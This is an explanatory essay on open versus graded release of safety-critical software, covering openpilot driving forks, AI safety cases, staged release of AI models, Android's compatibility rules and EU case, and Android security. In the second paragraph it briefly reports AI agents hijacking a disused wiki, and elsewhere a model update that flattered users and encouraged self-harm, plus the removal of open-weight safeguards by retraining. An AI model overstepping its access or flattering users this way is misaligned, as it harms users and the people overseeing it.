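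A safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided, which engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues think that much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI risks this, because it relies on tests that failed to find dangerous behaviour in a finished model. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash. OpenAI now says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue training their most advanced models. But its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

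A maker that controls the system also controls much of what outsiders learn about it. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a driverless taxi company, dragged an injured person along a road in California. Cruise lost its permit in the state after it failed to report this fully and promptly. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents involving its AI agents only after others reported them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). Reuters reported that in one case OpenAI officials knew that agents had hijacked a disused German wiki and chose not to disclose it. The company replied that this was not a security incident, and has since begun publishing regular reports on misbehaviour by its models.

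To deal with this, Shladover wants state or federal regulators to approve a safety case before deployment and audit how companies manage safety. Companies would also have to report every crash, every near miss and every time a human had to take over. His version of controlled deployment relies less on the maker's honesty than on a regulator with the power to demand information and stop the cars, as California did with Cruise. Open code would help such a regulator, and a safety case doesn't require secrecy. Comma.ai could publish a safety case for its official version on a particular car, but it couldn't write one for forks it has never seen.

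### What the two sides would need to know

Some of the disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof, which crash statistics cannot settle. Much of the rest is about facts, such as whether people who run forks crash more often per mile than people who drive the same cars with the official version or the factory system. If they don't, keeping forks off the road becomes hard to justify. Another factual question is how much of the evidence from one car or version still holds for the next. If most of it does, a small fork could rely on comma.ai's tests instead of starting from zero.

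The two sides also make different guesses about how faults will be handled. Supporters of control expect cars to keep running old copies of open software long after a fix is available, while supporters of openness expect closed makers to keep quiet about faults that outsiders would have found and published. To test these guesses, a researcher would need to know how long each serious fault went undiscovered, how long the maker took to admit it, and how many cars still ran the faulty version a month after the fix.

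## The case for graded release

Most of those figures can only come from software that people already use, so they aren't available before release. With **graded release**, the maker gets around this by widening access in steps, taking each step only if the evidence so far is good enough. If the software is dangerous, few people have it when somebody notices.

Suppose a new version of driving software injures people ten times as often as human drivers do, and each car drives 30 miles a day using it. Kalra and Paddock's injury figure implies that human drivers cause about 0.77 injuries per million miles. The table shows the average number of injuries in the first month.

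| Cars with the new version | Miles in the month | Injuries at the human rate | Injuries at ten times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45,000 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 500 | 450,000 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| 30,000 | 27 million | 21 | 208 |

With 500 cars, three or four injuries in a month would look suspicious, because human drivers would probably have caused none. Sending the same version to all 30,000 cars at once would injure about 208 people. With only 50 cars, the month would probably pass without an injury even though the software is dangerous. The first step therefore has to include enough cars to reveal a bad version, and some people may get hurt as a result.

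### The steps in between

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, criticize most debate about releasing AI for treating the choice as binary. An AI company has at least four options once it lets outsiders use a model. The most cautious is a hosted service, where users send requests over the internet and the weights stay on the company's computers. The company can monitor use, block a customer or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

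The company can also give vetted users more access than the public, including access to the weights. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already share data this way, with approved researchers who must keep it secure. The next step is to publish the weights without the training data, roughly as comma.ai did with its driving model. A full release adds the data and the training code, so others can rebuild the model and check what it was trained on.

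The first option relies on a distant server, which is a problem for cars. At 65 mph a car travels 29 metres a second, so it would go almost three metres while waiting a tenth of a second for an answer. *Open Technical Problems* describes an alternative called hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure devices. According to the paper, locking is unlikely to be practical for most AI models, but a driving system already comes with its own device. Comma.ai could first sell devices that run only its tested version, then let a few fork developers load their own versions, and later publish the software.

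### GPT-2

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at graded release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. In February it announced a model with 1.5 billion weights but published only a version less than a tenth that size, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

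The GPT-2 episode showed that a company can hold a model back for nine months, learn something about it and then publish it, but not that waiting prevented any harm. Perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare, or perhaps GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Seeing little misuse of the weaker versions was also poor evidence about the full model, since a spammer may find a weaker version useless and the full one useful. And OpenAI didn't fully control the timing, because in August two recent graduates published a model of the same size that they had built from OpenAI's published description.

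### Who judges the evidence

OpenAI judged its own release in 2019, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want outsiders to set the standard. They would leave most models open. Above certain risk thresholds, a model with clear scientific benefits would be available only to researchers with verified credentials or through a **sandbox**, where people can experiment with it without getting its weights. They would not release a model if there is no safe way to do so, and they accept that most people may never have access to some models.

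Özcan and colleagues do not number these tiers or list the evidence each one requires. They want AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to set the thresholds and tests together with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. They suggest the safety case as a format for the evidence. This is a sensible division of labour, but a developer with a finished model cannot use the scheme until somebody sets the thresholds.

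Toh and Jain make a more specific proposal, sorting AI systems into three tiers according to how capable a system is, how independently it acts, how much harm it could do in its field, and what its developer offers it for. A system belongs in the highest tier that any one of these factors indicates. Small models for teaching would be open to everyone, research models might require registration, and nobody could download the most advanced ones. An independent body would assign the tiers and consider whether a model's safeguards survive retraining meant to remove them.

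Under these criteria, a driving model might be placed in the top tier even though it is much smaller than a chatbot, because it acts for long periods and controls something dangerous. In that case nobody could download openpilot. The scheme restricts who gets the software but has no separate rule for where they may use it, which matters at least as much for a car.

Few developers could supply the evidence today. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They checked for four "proportional evaluation" practices (PE1 to PE4), which they proposed because existing evaluations, designed mostly for closed models, miss risks that come with open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met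 none.

One such risk is that users can retrain an open model. *Open Technical Problems*, whose first author, Stephen Casper, also worked on the RAND review, recommends that developers retrain the model on harmful examples before release and measure what it can then do. It cites gpt-oss as the only known frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. That developer, OpenAI, also asked outsiders to check its method. One of them, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI had tested for biological, chemical and hacking abilities. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI made that decision alone.

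RAND's review measured how developers test their models, not how dangerous the models are, so a family that fails it may still be safe. But if a regulator had required all four practices before release, it would have blocked 36 of the 37 families until their developers did more work.

### Amateur-built aircraft

The United States' rules for home-built aircraft are a working example of graded release. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets amateurs fly these aircraft under an "experimental" certificate, which doesn't require them to meet the design standards for factory-built aeroplanes. An inspector examines the finished aircraft before it gets the certificate, which comes with operating limits.

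According to Kitplanes' column for builders, *Ask the DAR*, the owner must then complete a test period of at least 25 hours if the engine and propeller are a certified combination, or at least 40 if they are not, and an inspector can ask for more. eCFR's *Flight test areas* allows test flights only "over open water, or sparsely populated areas, having light air traffic". To leave the assigned area, the owner must show that the aircraft is controllable at all its normal speeds and in every manoeuvre it will perform, and that it has no hazardous features, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile.

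After testing, most homebuilt aircraft may fly over towns, usually on condition that they stay high enough to land safely if the engine fails, according to EAA's *Are homebuilt aircraft allowed to operate over densely populated areas?* The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) still bars owners from carrying people or goods for pay.

Suppose the same rule applied to someone who installs a fork of openpilot in a Honda Civic. An inspector would check that the camera points the right way, that touching the brake pedal switches the system off, that the steering limit works on this car and that driver monitoring detects when the driver looks away. The inspector would also record the software's fingerprint. The owner would then drive for 40 hours with the system on, first on a closed track and later on quiet roads. Even after passing, the owner could not use the car as a taxi.

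Forty hours at 50 mph is 2,000 miles. This is enough to discover a badly mounted camera or a car that wanders in its lane, but it says almost nothing about the crash rate. If the fork injured people ten times as often as human drivers do, its chance of finishing the test without an injury would still be

(1 − 0.0000077)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98.5%

Owners could pool their results, however. Kalra and Paddock's method requires 3.9 million miles without an injury, and 2,000 people testing the same version in the same model of car would cover 4 million. A fork with 500 users would cover only 1 million. Somebody would also have to collect every report, including those from owners who lost interest after a crash.

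The rule about sparsely populated areas is harder to copy for roads. A pilot who crashes in a desert mostly endangers himself, but any public road has other people on it. Different roads also carry different risks, such as fast traffic on a motorway or pedestrians on a village street. The FAA said in a letter that it cannot give "discrete definitions" of terms such as "densely populated area". A road regulator could be more exact by listing the permitted roads and requiring the software to switch itself off elsewhere, but the developer of a fork could delete that function.

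Software is also easier to change than an aeroplane, and the changes are harder for an inspector to see. An owner could pass the inspection in the morning and install another fork of the software in the afternoon. The device could check the software's fingerprint each time the car starts, provided that the owner cannot disable the check. The regulator would then have to decide which updates need retesting. Many owners would put off installing fixes, including fixes to the brakes, if every update required another 40 hours of testing, but the first inspection would soon be worthless if no update required any. Someone would have to sort the updates by how much they affect safety, as engineers do when they prepare a safety case.

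### Objections from both sides

Supporters of open release object that graded release delays real benefits because of risks nobody has measured. The US telecommunications agency NTIA noted in 2024 that the research between stages can take weeks, months or sometimes years. During that time, outside researchers may be unable to do safety research that requires direct access to a model's weights. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, argue that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. Even a moderate burden favours large companies, because a volunteer can manage 40 hours of driving but probably not a full safety case.

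The objection to graded release is strongest when the new version improves safety. If it brakes earlier for stopped cars, everyone waiting for it keeps driving with the worse version. The length of each stage should therefore depend on what the new version replaces, and a small repair to a known fault should move through the stages quickly.

Supporters of control object that the last step, releasing the weights, cannot be undone, however carefully the developer took the earlier ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls open-weight release "one-directional" and says that evaluations before it should use more cautious limits than those for closed models. Running the hosted service for longer does not solve this, because it tests the model with its safeguards on. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that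 Z.ai, a Chinese developer, can guard its own hosted version of GLM-5.2, but anyone who runs the weights elsewhere can remove the safeguards. A developer therefore needs a different kind of evidence before releasing the weights, such as the retraining test.

The first few hundred people to try a new version of driving software are likely to be enthusiasts who know its weaknesses and watch the road closely. Their good safety record may not hold for the commuters who get it later and look at their phones while driving.

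Both sides can point out that a developer in another country may skip the steps. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to run more tests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. A strict national rule might delay only the developers who obey it. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wants the US government to end its exemption for open models, which apparently covers Chinese ones too. Not all developers abroad are indifferent, however. Z.ai helped write the framework that recommends more cautious limits.

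This objection is much weaker for cars, because a regulator can require the steps for driving with the software instead of for publishing it. Google does something comparable with Android. Anyone may change the code, but Google's apps come only on phones that pass its tests. A programmer in another country could publish a fork of openpilot without asking anyone, but anyone who wanted to use it on a road in Ohio would still need the inspection and the 40 hours. The regulator would have to catch drivers who skipped them, which would be hard because a police officer at the roadside cannot see which software is steering.

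## What is open in Android and what Google controls

Google can set conditions for Android phones because it gives away only part of their software. The free part is the Android Open Source Project (AOSP), the base of the operating system. Google keeps control of its own apps, its app store and the Android name, and most phone makers want all of them. Hotz wanted comma.ai to be the Android of self-driving cars, but his 2016 release resembled only the free part of Android.

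### Why Google gave away an operating system

In 2005 Google bought the company that had started Android, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026), which ended a long legal dispute over Android. Google earned most of its money from advertisements next to search results, and people were beginning to search on their phones, where another company could decide which search engine they saw. Fortune's *Google’s new mobile alliance* (2007) reported that when Google announced Android that year, it complained that mobile networks controlled phone software too tightly. Google promised to let phone makers use Android "under the most liberal open source license".

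A free operating system saves phone makers the cost of writing or buying one, so they can sell more phones. Most of those phones come with Google's search, and Google earns money when their owners use it. In a hypothetical example, spending $1 billion a year on Android would pay for itself if Google earned $2 more a year from each of 500 million people than it would have if they had used another phone.

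Hotz followed the same reasoning. "Our goal is to basically own the network," he told The Verge, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *George Hotz Releases Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software*. He told Korosec that the network might one day make money if owners of self-driving cars could send them out to work for Uber and split the earnings with Uber and comma.ai. Until then, the network would supply comma.ai with driving data.

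Google's business plan gave it more reason to police forks than Comma.ai's did, and this difference affects safety. Google already had a search engine that made money, and a version of Android without it earned Google nothing, so Google had a commercial reason to control which versions phone makers sold. Comma.ai's income was years away, and even a badly made fork would have been useful to it if the fork sent back recordings, although a crash could have hurt the company's reputation.

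### From the free code to the app store

A phone maker can use only the free code, or it can also sign a series of agreements with Google. The last row of the table describes agreements that the European Union later penalised.

| What the maker wants | What it must do | What it loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| The AOSP code | Follow a short, free licence | The right to use the code |
| Compatible status | Meet Google's written definition and pass its tests | The assurance that Android apps will run, and access to everything below |
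| The Android name | Be compatible and sign an agreement | It must sell the phone under another name |
| Google's apps and the Play Store | Be compatible and sign a further licence | The store, the apps and the functions that many other apps rely on |
| The same apps, under the penalised agreements | Sell no incompatible version of Android on any phone | Google's apps on all its phones |

Google publishes the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as the MIT licence that comma.ai chose. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Compatibility Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, Google cannot stop a company from launching a phone with an obsolete version of Android. It can only refuse to license the Play Store for that phone.

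Google writes the compatibility definition for each version after consulting phone makers. The definition requires every phone to have a camera, for example, so people who write camera apps can rely on one being there. Makers then run the Compatibility Test Suite, a free program that checks how the phone behaves. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Compatibility program overview*, they can run it throughout development and do not have to send the phone to an outside tester. Makers are free to redesign the home screen, the dialler and the colours, which have little effect on other companies' apps.

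Google needs a written definition as well as tests, partly because tests cannot cover everything. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Compatibility Definition Document*, a program can check that the graphics functions are present and respond correctly, but not that the picture on the screen looks right. Google itself also usually checks a phone before it licenses the Play Store. Most of this effort goes into making sure that apps run, which is much easier to test than whether a car will detect a cyclist.

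Few companies can manage without the Play Store, which the EU's judges described as a "must have", although one that is already famous can manage without the Android name. A phone without Google's software may also have trouble with apps that Google did not write. Many of these rely on Google's private programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another's functions. For example, a taxi app might use Google's software to draw its map. On a phone without that software, the map fails, and the taxi company has to rewrite part of its app or do without those customers.

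The judges noted, and Google did not dispute, that the gap between these interfaces and the functions in the free code widened between 2011 and 2018. Phone makers still had the same right to copy the code in 2018, but the code alone ran fewer of the apps people wanted.

A phone maker that left Google's system would also lose income, which makes it harder for a competing system to win makers over. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, in *Overview of Google’s agreements with OEMs and MNOs* (2025), describes how phone makers in the UK pay Google a fee per phone for its apps, while Google pays them to display its search and Chrome browser prominently. The authority examined five makers that together had about three quarters of the UK's Android smartphones in 2024. Google's payments to each maker at least covered the fees, and Google also shared revenue with each one.

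Google's anti-fragmentation agreements were its most restrictive contracts with phone makers. Fragmentation is the splitting of a system into versions that cannot run the same apps. A phone maker that signed an agreement promised not to sell any phone with an incompatible version of Android, even one without Google apps. Google licensed the Play Store only to makers that had signed.

Suppose a maker sells 10 million Android phones a year at a profit of $10 each, and expects to sell another 300,000 running a fork of Android. At the same profit per phone, the fork would earn $3 million. But if Google then withholds its apps from all the maker's other phones, and a third of their buyers go elsewhere, the maker loses $33 million. It would have to sell 3.3 million phones with the fork, eleven times as many as expected, to make up for this. If Google withheld its apps only from the phones with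 the fork, the maker could try it at little risk.

### Acer, Aliyun and Amazon

In September 2012 Acer, then the world's fourth-largest computer manufacturer, was about to launch a phone in China that ran Aliyun, an operating system that the Chinese internet company Alibaba had developed. The phone, the CloudMobile A800, was to cost 2,999 yuan ($473), according to The Next Web's *Google forced Android partner Acer to cancel joint smartphone launch, Alibaba claims* (2012). Acer cancelled the launch event in Shanghai when journalists were already flying to it, according to Android Central's *Acer forced to halt device launch over Android compliance*.

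Alibaba said that Google had threatened to stop working with Acer on Android, and to stop licensing other technology to it, if the phone ran Aliyun. The wording of the threat is Alibaba's, but Google's explanation confirms the rule behind it. Acer belonged to the Open Handset Alliance, the group of companies that launched Android with Google. Two days after the cancellation, Google said that all members had promised not to ship incompatible Android devices, according to *Acer-Aliyun Phone Launch Delayed After Google Pressure*, a report on Alibaba's news site, Alizila.

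The two companies then argued about whether Aliyun was a version of Android. Andy Rubin, who ran Android at Google, wrote that Aliyun used Android's runtime, the part that runs apps, and tried but failed to be compatible. MarTech's *Acer Can’t Work On “Non-Compatible Android”* reproduces his post, in which he also expressed surprise that an Alibaba executive had said, "We want to be the Android of China". An Alibaba executive replied that Aliyun was outside the Android ecosystem and did not have to be compatible with it, according to Slashdot's *Google Pressured Acer/Alibaba Because of Android Compatibility Issues*.

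Google also had a complaint unrelated to compatibility. Liliputing's *Google cracks down on incompatible versions of Android* reported that Aliyun's app store offered what looked like pirated copies of Google's own apps, and that the website Android Police had confirmed the store was distributing other developers' apps without permission. Google had good reason to object, but it could have objected to the store without stopping the phone.

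The phone was meant for China, which the European Commission later left out when it assessed the dominance of Google's app store. Not having the Play Store on that one phone would presumably have mattered little to Acer. The rest of its Android business mattered more, and releasing the phone would have put that business at risk.

Unlike Acer, Amazon was free to sell devices with an incompatible version of Android, because it wasn't a member of the alliance and had no agreement with Google that prohibited this. It used the free code to build its own system, Fire OS, and sold it on its own tablets with its own app store.

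But Amazon also wanted other companies to make Fire OS devices. Six of the largest phone makers refused and told Amazon that making them would clearly breach their agreements with Google. The licence had let Amazon copy Android, but Amazon could not find manufacturers for its version. After those refusals, a company with less money and no devices or store of its own would have had no way to get its version to users.

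### The European case

FairSearch, an association of technology companies, complained about Google in 2013 to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. When the Commission decided the case on 18 July 2018, about 80% of the world's smart mobile devices ran Android. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for abusing its dominant position. DW describes the fine as the EU's highest in an antitrust case up to that point.

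The European Commission objected to three kinds of agreement. Phone makers that wanted the Play Store had to install Google's search and Chrome. They also had to promise not to sell devices running incompatible versions of Android. Google also shared advertising revenue with makers and mobile networks that agreed not to install a rival search service on an agreed range of devices.

Google appealed. In September 2022 the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld most of the decision but rejected the finding on revenue sharing, because the Commission had made mistakes in its analysis and had denied Google a hearing on it. The court set the fine at €4.125 billion (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court largely confirms the Commission’s decision*, 2022). Google appealed again and lost on 2 July 2026. According to the higher court's press release, the anti-fragmentation agreements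 were liable to limit the market for incompatible versions of Android and so to strengthen Google's dominance (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds Google’s fine of around €4.1 billion*, 2026).

Neither the Commission nor the judges objected to Google giving Android away. The Commission acknowledged that Android had created opportunities for Google's competitors, which supports Lambert and Xu's claim that Android opened up the phone market. It also accepted that Google may require compatibility from phones that carry its apps. It objected to the agreements on forks only because they also covered phones without those apps.

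### Protecting apps or keeping out rivals

Google's practical argument for demanding compatibility was that if every phone maker changed Android as it liked, developers would have to write and test their apps separately for each version. The Android Developers Blog (2011) called it unrealistic to expect apps to work flawlessly across incompatible devices and noted that Google's anti-fragmentation programme had existed since Android 1.0. CCIA's *European Commission Issues Problematic Antitrust Decision Against Android* also defended the agreements as a way to keep Android stable. CCIA is a technology trade association that later supported Google in court.

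This argument works best for phones sold under the Android name, because a buyer who finds that half the apps crash will probably blame Android, and perhaps Google. It is weaker for a phone with a different name and no Google apps. The General Court suggested that Google could have forbidden makers of incompatible phones to use its names, which would have restricted competition less. Google replied that this would not prevent confusion, but the court found that Google had given no detailed evidence for that claim.

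Google also argued that fragmentation could have threatened Android's survival. The General Court pointed to Android's growth, and Google answered that the growth might have been slower without the agreements. Google's answer is fair, because Android's success under the agreements doesn't show that they were unnecessary. Google wanted the judges to look at open-source systems that had done less to prevent fragmentation. The General Court didn't think it needed to decide whether fragmentation was harmful, and the Court of Justice would not reopen the facts, since it hears appeals only on points of law.

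The Commission's best evidence was Google's internal documents and public statements, which convinced the General Court that Google had knowingly used the agreements to limit the market for incompatible forks. Google may also have sincerely wanted to protect developers, since the same promise from phone makers served both purposes. Only the part of the promise that covered phones without Google's apps is hard to explain by a concern for compatibility alone.

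Nobody knows how well forks would have done without the agreements. Google argued in court that phone makers would have avoided incompatible versions anyway because they wanted its programming interfaces. The courts held that the Commission did not have to work out what would have happened, since it had shown in other ways that the agreements restricted competition. If Google was right, its control over phone makers came mostly from the store and the interfaces, and it could have kept most of that control without the agreements that stopped Acer from releasing its phone.

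### Fewer chances to see the code

Google has since made the free part of Android less open in practice, without changing the licence. In 2025 it moved development to private branches, working copies of the code that outsiders cannot see. Since 27 March of that year, the Android Open Source Project has directed outside developers to a branch that contains the latest version Google has released, instead of the project's main public branch.

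Google also publishes that code less often. According to a notice reproduced by Droid Life, from 2026 Google would publish source code only in the second and fourth quarters of each year. It was already slow in 2025, when the Android 16 QPR1 update came out in September and its source code two months later, according to Heise's *Google halves release cycle for AOSP source code*. Heise expected the new schedule to make work harder for people who maintain their own versions of Android.

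According to LWN (2026), Google said the change simplifies development and gives outside developers more stable and secure code. The schedule for security patches stayed the same. Two finished releases may well be easier to build on than a stream of half-finished work, but developers who disagree with a design decision now see it only when Google has finished it, while phone makers with private agreements may see it much earlier.

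An open licence covers only the code that its owner has published, and the owner decides when to publish more. Under the MIT licence, Comma.ai could give its customers a new driving model six months before publishing it, and everyone would still have the right to copy the older model.

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must open 11 Android features to competing AI services, giving them the same access as Google's own. These features matter to assistants such as Google's Gemini. Google had already published the base of the operating system, but that had not given rival assistants the same abilities on the phone.

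### A certificate for driving software

Android shows that a company can let anyone copy its code and still have most devices that run it meet a common standard, so it is a precedent for open code that many manufacturers distribute under one company's certification. It only weakly supports publishing software and leaving the rest to whoever downloads it, because Fire OS, the best-known attempt to do without Google's certificate, was not widely adopted even with Amazon's backing.

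Comma.ai could easily copy the first steps. It could write a definition that requires forks to keep the steering limit and driver monitoring, publish a free test program, and reserve the name openpilot for forks that pass. Fork developers would then know what to preserve, and drivers would have some way to tell which forks keep these safeguards.

Android's approach is hard to apply to driving software because a fork that fails certification would lose little that it needs. An uncertified phone loses the Play Store, which most buyers notice at once. Comma.ai could refuse a fork its name or access to its servers, but the car would steer just as it did before. Google also deals with a limited number of companies that sign contracts and have millions of sales to lose, while anyone with a supported car can install a fork at home.

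Market pressure would not remove a dangerous fork. The owner of a phone that cannot run a banking app buys another brand next time, but a driver may be satisfied with a fork that has no driver monitoring until the car hits someone.

For these reasons, a certificate for driving software would probably need legal force, like the certificate for home-built aircraft. Comma.ai would be a poor choice to issue it alone, because it would be judging forks that compete with its own version. In the dispute about Android forks, the EU accepted that Google may withhold its apps from incompatible phones, but not that it may keep those phones off the market. A cyclist would want the certificate to keep dangerous forks off the road, so that decision should belong to a public authority that sells no driving software.

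## Android's security record

Android, on sale since 2008, offers some evidence of how far openness spreads hazards, which partly determines whether driving software needs such a certificate. Android is open in three ways that people often confuse. Google publishes the code, so anyone can search it for flaws or build a device with it. Many companies make Android phones, so most security fixes have to pass through several of them. Owners can install apps from anywhere, including apps that steal from them. A system can be open in some of these ways but not others. Microsoft keeps most of the code of Windows private, yet many manufacturers sell PCs that run it, and owners install whatever they like.

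### Stagefright

In July 2015 Joshua Drake, a researcher at the security company Zimperium, announced several flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that processes video. As with Heartbleed, the software used numbers in the data it received without properly checking them. A malicious video could contain sizes so large that their sum overflowed, like a mileage counter going back to zero. Stagefright then reserved too little memory and wrote the rest of the video over whatever came next, which could let an attacker run commands on the phone. Many phones began processing a video message before the owner opened it, so the attacker needed only a phone number. Zimperium estimated that 950 million devices had the flaws.

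Drake had reported the flaws to Google in April and included patches. Google added the patches to its own code within two days, but most phones still lacked them when he went public more than three months later.

At that time, a security fix had to pass through several companies before it reached a phone. The chip maker added it to the version of Android it had adapted to its processors. The phone manufacturer merged that version with its own changes, such as a redesigned camera app, and tested the result on each model it still supported. A network operator often ran more tests before releasing the update to the phones it had sold. The owner then had to install the update and restart the phone. Any of them could stop the fix by doing nothing, and the manufacturer had little reason to hurry because it had already sold the phone.

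Thomas, Beresford and Rice (2015), in *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem*, measured the result with an app that recorded which software 20,400 volunteers' devices were running. On average, 87.7% of the devices were exposed to at least one of 11 known critical flaws. The researchers, who worked at Cambridge University, also gave each manufacturer a score out of 10:

4f + 3u + 6 / (1 + eᵐ)

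f is the share of a manufacturer's devices free of known critical flaws, u is the share running its newest version of Android, and m is the average number of known flaws that it has not yet fixed on any device. A manufacturer with every device up to date and no unfixed flaws would score 4 + 3 + 3 = 10.

Android as a whole scored 2.9. Google's own Nexus phones scored 5.2, and LG did best among the other manufacturers with 4.0. Nexus phones were built on the same published code as the rest, so publication can't explain their higher score. They got their updates straight from Google. Google partly funded the study and presumably liked a conclusion that mostly blamed the manufacturers, but the recorded software versions support it.

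Publishing the code still affected the response to Stagefright. Once Google publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, while millions of phones still run the old version. They can also compare versions of closed programs, but it takes more work. Publishing the code also lets outsiders check the fix. In August 2015 the security company Exodus Intelligence examined one of the Stagefright fixes, which was only four lines long, and found that a video could still get past it, so Google had to send out a second fix.

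### Shortening the route

Google responded in August 2015 by promising monthly security updates for Nexus phones and publishing a monthly bulletin of the flaws it had fixed. It gives manufacturers the fixes about a month before each bulletin, so they can prepare their updates before attackers see the repaired code. Phones also began to show the date of their latest security fixes, so owners could see how far behind their phones were.

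In 2017 Google introduced Project Treble, which separates the main part of Android from the code that a chip maker writes for its hardware. The two parts communicate through a fixed interface. As long as both keep to it, a manufacturer can fix the main part without waiting for the chip maker to adapt its code again.

*Deploying Android Security Updates* (Jones, Yen and colleagues, 2020) studied how quickly fixes reached phones in the United States between 2015 and 2019. Manufacturers and network operators took a median of 24 days to release an update, and phones took a median of another 11 days to install it. Updates reached phones with Treble seven days sooner on average, but still took 19 days.

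The two medians suggest a typical delay of about five weeks. A new bulletin comes out every month, so a phone that is always five weeks behind never has all the published fixes. May's bulletin is already public by the time the phone receives April's fixes. With a ten-day delay, the phone would be behind for only about a third of each month.

The study covered only phones that still received updates, so it left out the worst cases. Google's figures for December 2025 showed about 42% of Android devices running versions older than Android 13, for which Google had stopped issuing security fixes by spring 2025. Some manufacturers may have written their own fixes for these phones, but a shorter route for updates doesn't help a phone whose manufacturer has stopped sending them.

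Google and Samsung now promise seven years of updates for their expensive models. Since 2019, Google has also been able to update some parts of Android through its own services, including parts that process video. On many newer phones, it could repair a flaw like Stagefright without asking the manufacturer. Google made Android safer by taking back control over updates while still publishing the code.

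### BADBOX 2.0

That only works on devices that carry Google's services. In March 2025 the security company HUMAN reported that criminals controlled more than a million cheap Android devices, mostly TV boxes but also tablets and projectors, in an operation it called BADBOX 2.0. Google put the number at more than 10 million in July, when it sued the people it held responsible. The devices were made in China and ran software built on the open-source Android code, without Google's certification.

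Some of the boxes had malicious software on them before the owner bought them. Others downloaded it during set-up, when the owner installed apps that the box required. The owner could watch television as usual while the box clicked on advertisements in the background. The criminals also sold access to the owner's internet connection, which let other criminals commit fraud or attack websites while appearing to be an ordinary home user.

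Google could act only where the scheme involved its own business. It closed advertising accounts that profited from the false clicks and set Play Protect, its malware scanner, to block apps connected with the scheme on certified devices. Its lawsuit in a New York federal court was against 25 unidentified defendants in China. But the infected boxes didn't have Play Protect or receive updates from Google, and Google had no agreement with their makers that it could threaten to end. The FBI advised owners to check their homes for suspicious devices and consider disconnecting them.

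Publishing Android's code made the infected boxes cheaper to build, and buyers wanted them because they ran Android apps. But the criminals added the malicious software themselves, and they could have added it to boxes running another free system, such as Linux. Without Android there would probably have been fewer infected boxes, though nobody knows how many fewer.

The certificate distinguished these boxes from devices Google had approved, but it failed to protect people because many buyers didn't know about it or cared more about the price. A voluntary certificate for openpilot forks would have the same weakness.

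### Google's identity check

Apps are the third source of security problems. Google has begun to require developers of sideloaded apps, which are installed from outside the phone's official store, to identify themselves. When it announced the plan in August 2025, it said sideloaded apps carried 50 times the malware risk of Play Store apps, according to Mint's *Google to block sideloading of apps from unverified developers on Android devices*. By March 2026, Google had raised the figure to "over 90 times" in *Android developer verification* (2026).

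The risk of sideloading depends on this ratio and on how many Play Store installs are malicious. If one Play Store install in 100,000 were malicious, a rate ninety times higher would be about one in 1,100. If one in a million were, the sideloading rate would be about one in 11,000. The ratio also doesn't show that checking identities would help. Google's evidence for that comes from its own store, where it introduced similar checks in 2023 and says it has since seen fewer criminals exploit anonymity. Some of them may have moved to sideloaded apps instead.

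Google compares the rule to an identity check at an airport. The developer proves who they are and registers the app, and the phone checks that the app belongs to a registered developer. IlSoftware.it's *Android e sideloading* (2026) stresses that this process does not certify the app as safe.

A thief might phone people, pretend to be their bank and persuade them to install a fake banking app. When Google blocks the app, he can release it again the next day under another name. Under the new rule, he also needs another verified identity. He can carry on if he has a supply of stolen identities, but each new app takes him more time and money.

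The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google had planned to cover every app installed on a certified device in those countries, according to the Android Developers Blog, but it began with seven participating stores, including its own and Samsung's. Infobae's *Android comienza a bloquear APK no verificados en varios países* (2026) reported early complaints that the rule also affected apps from GitHub and F-Droid, a non-profit store for open-source apps. But IlSoftware.it, citing Google's guidance, and Tarde's *Google aperta regras para aplicativos no Brasil; entenda* both reported that direct downloads and other stores were still exempt.

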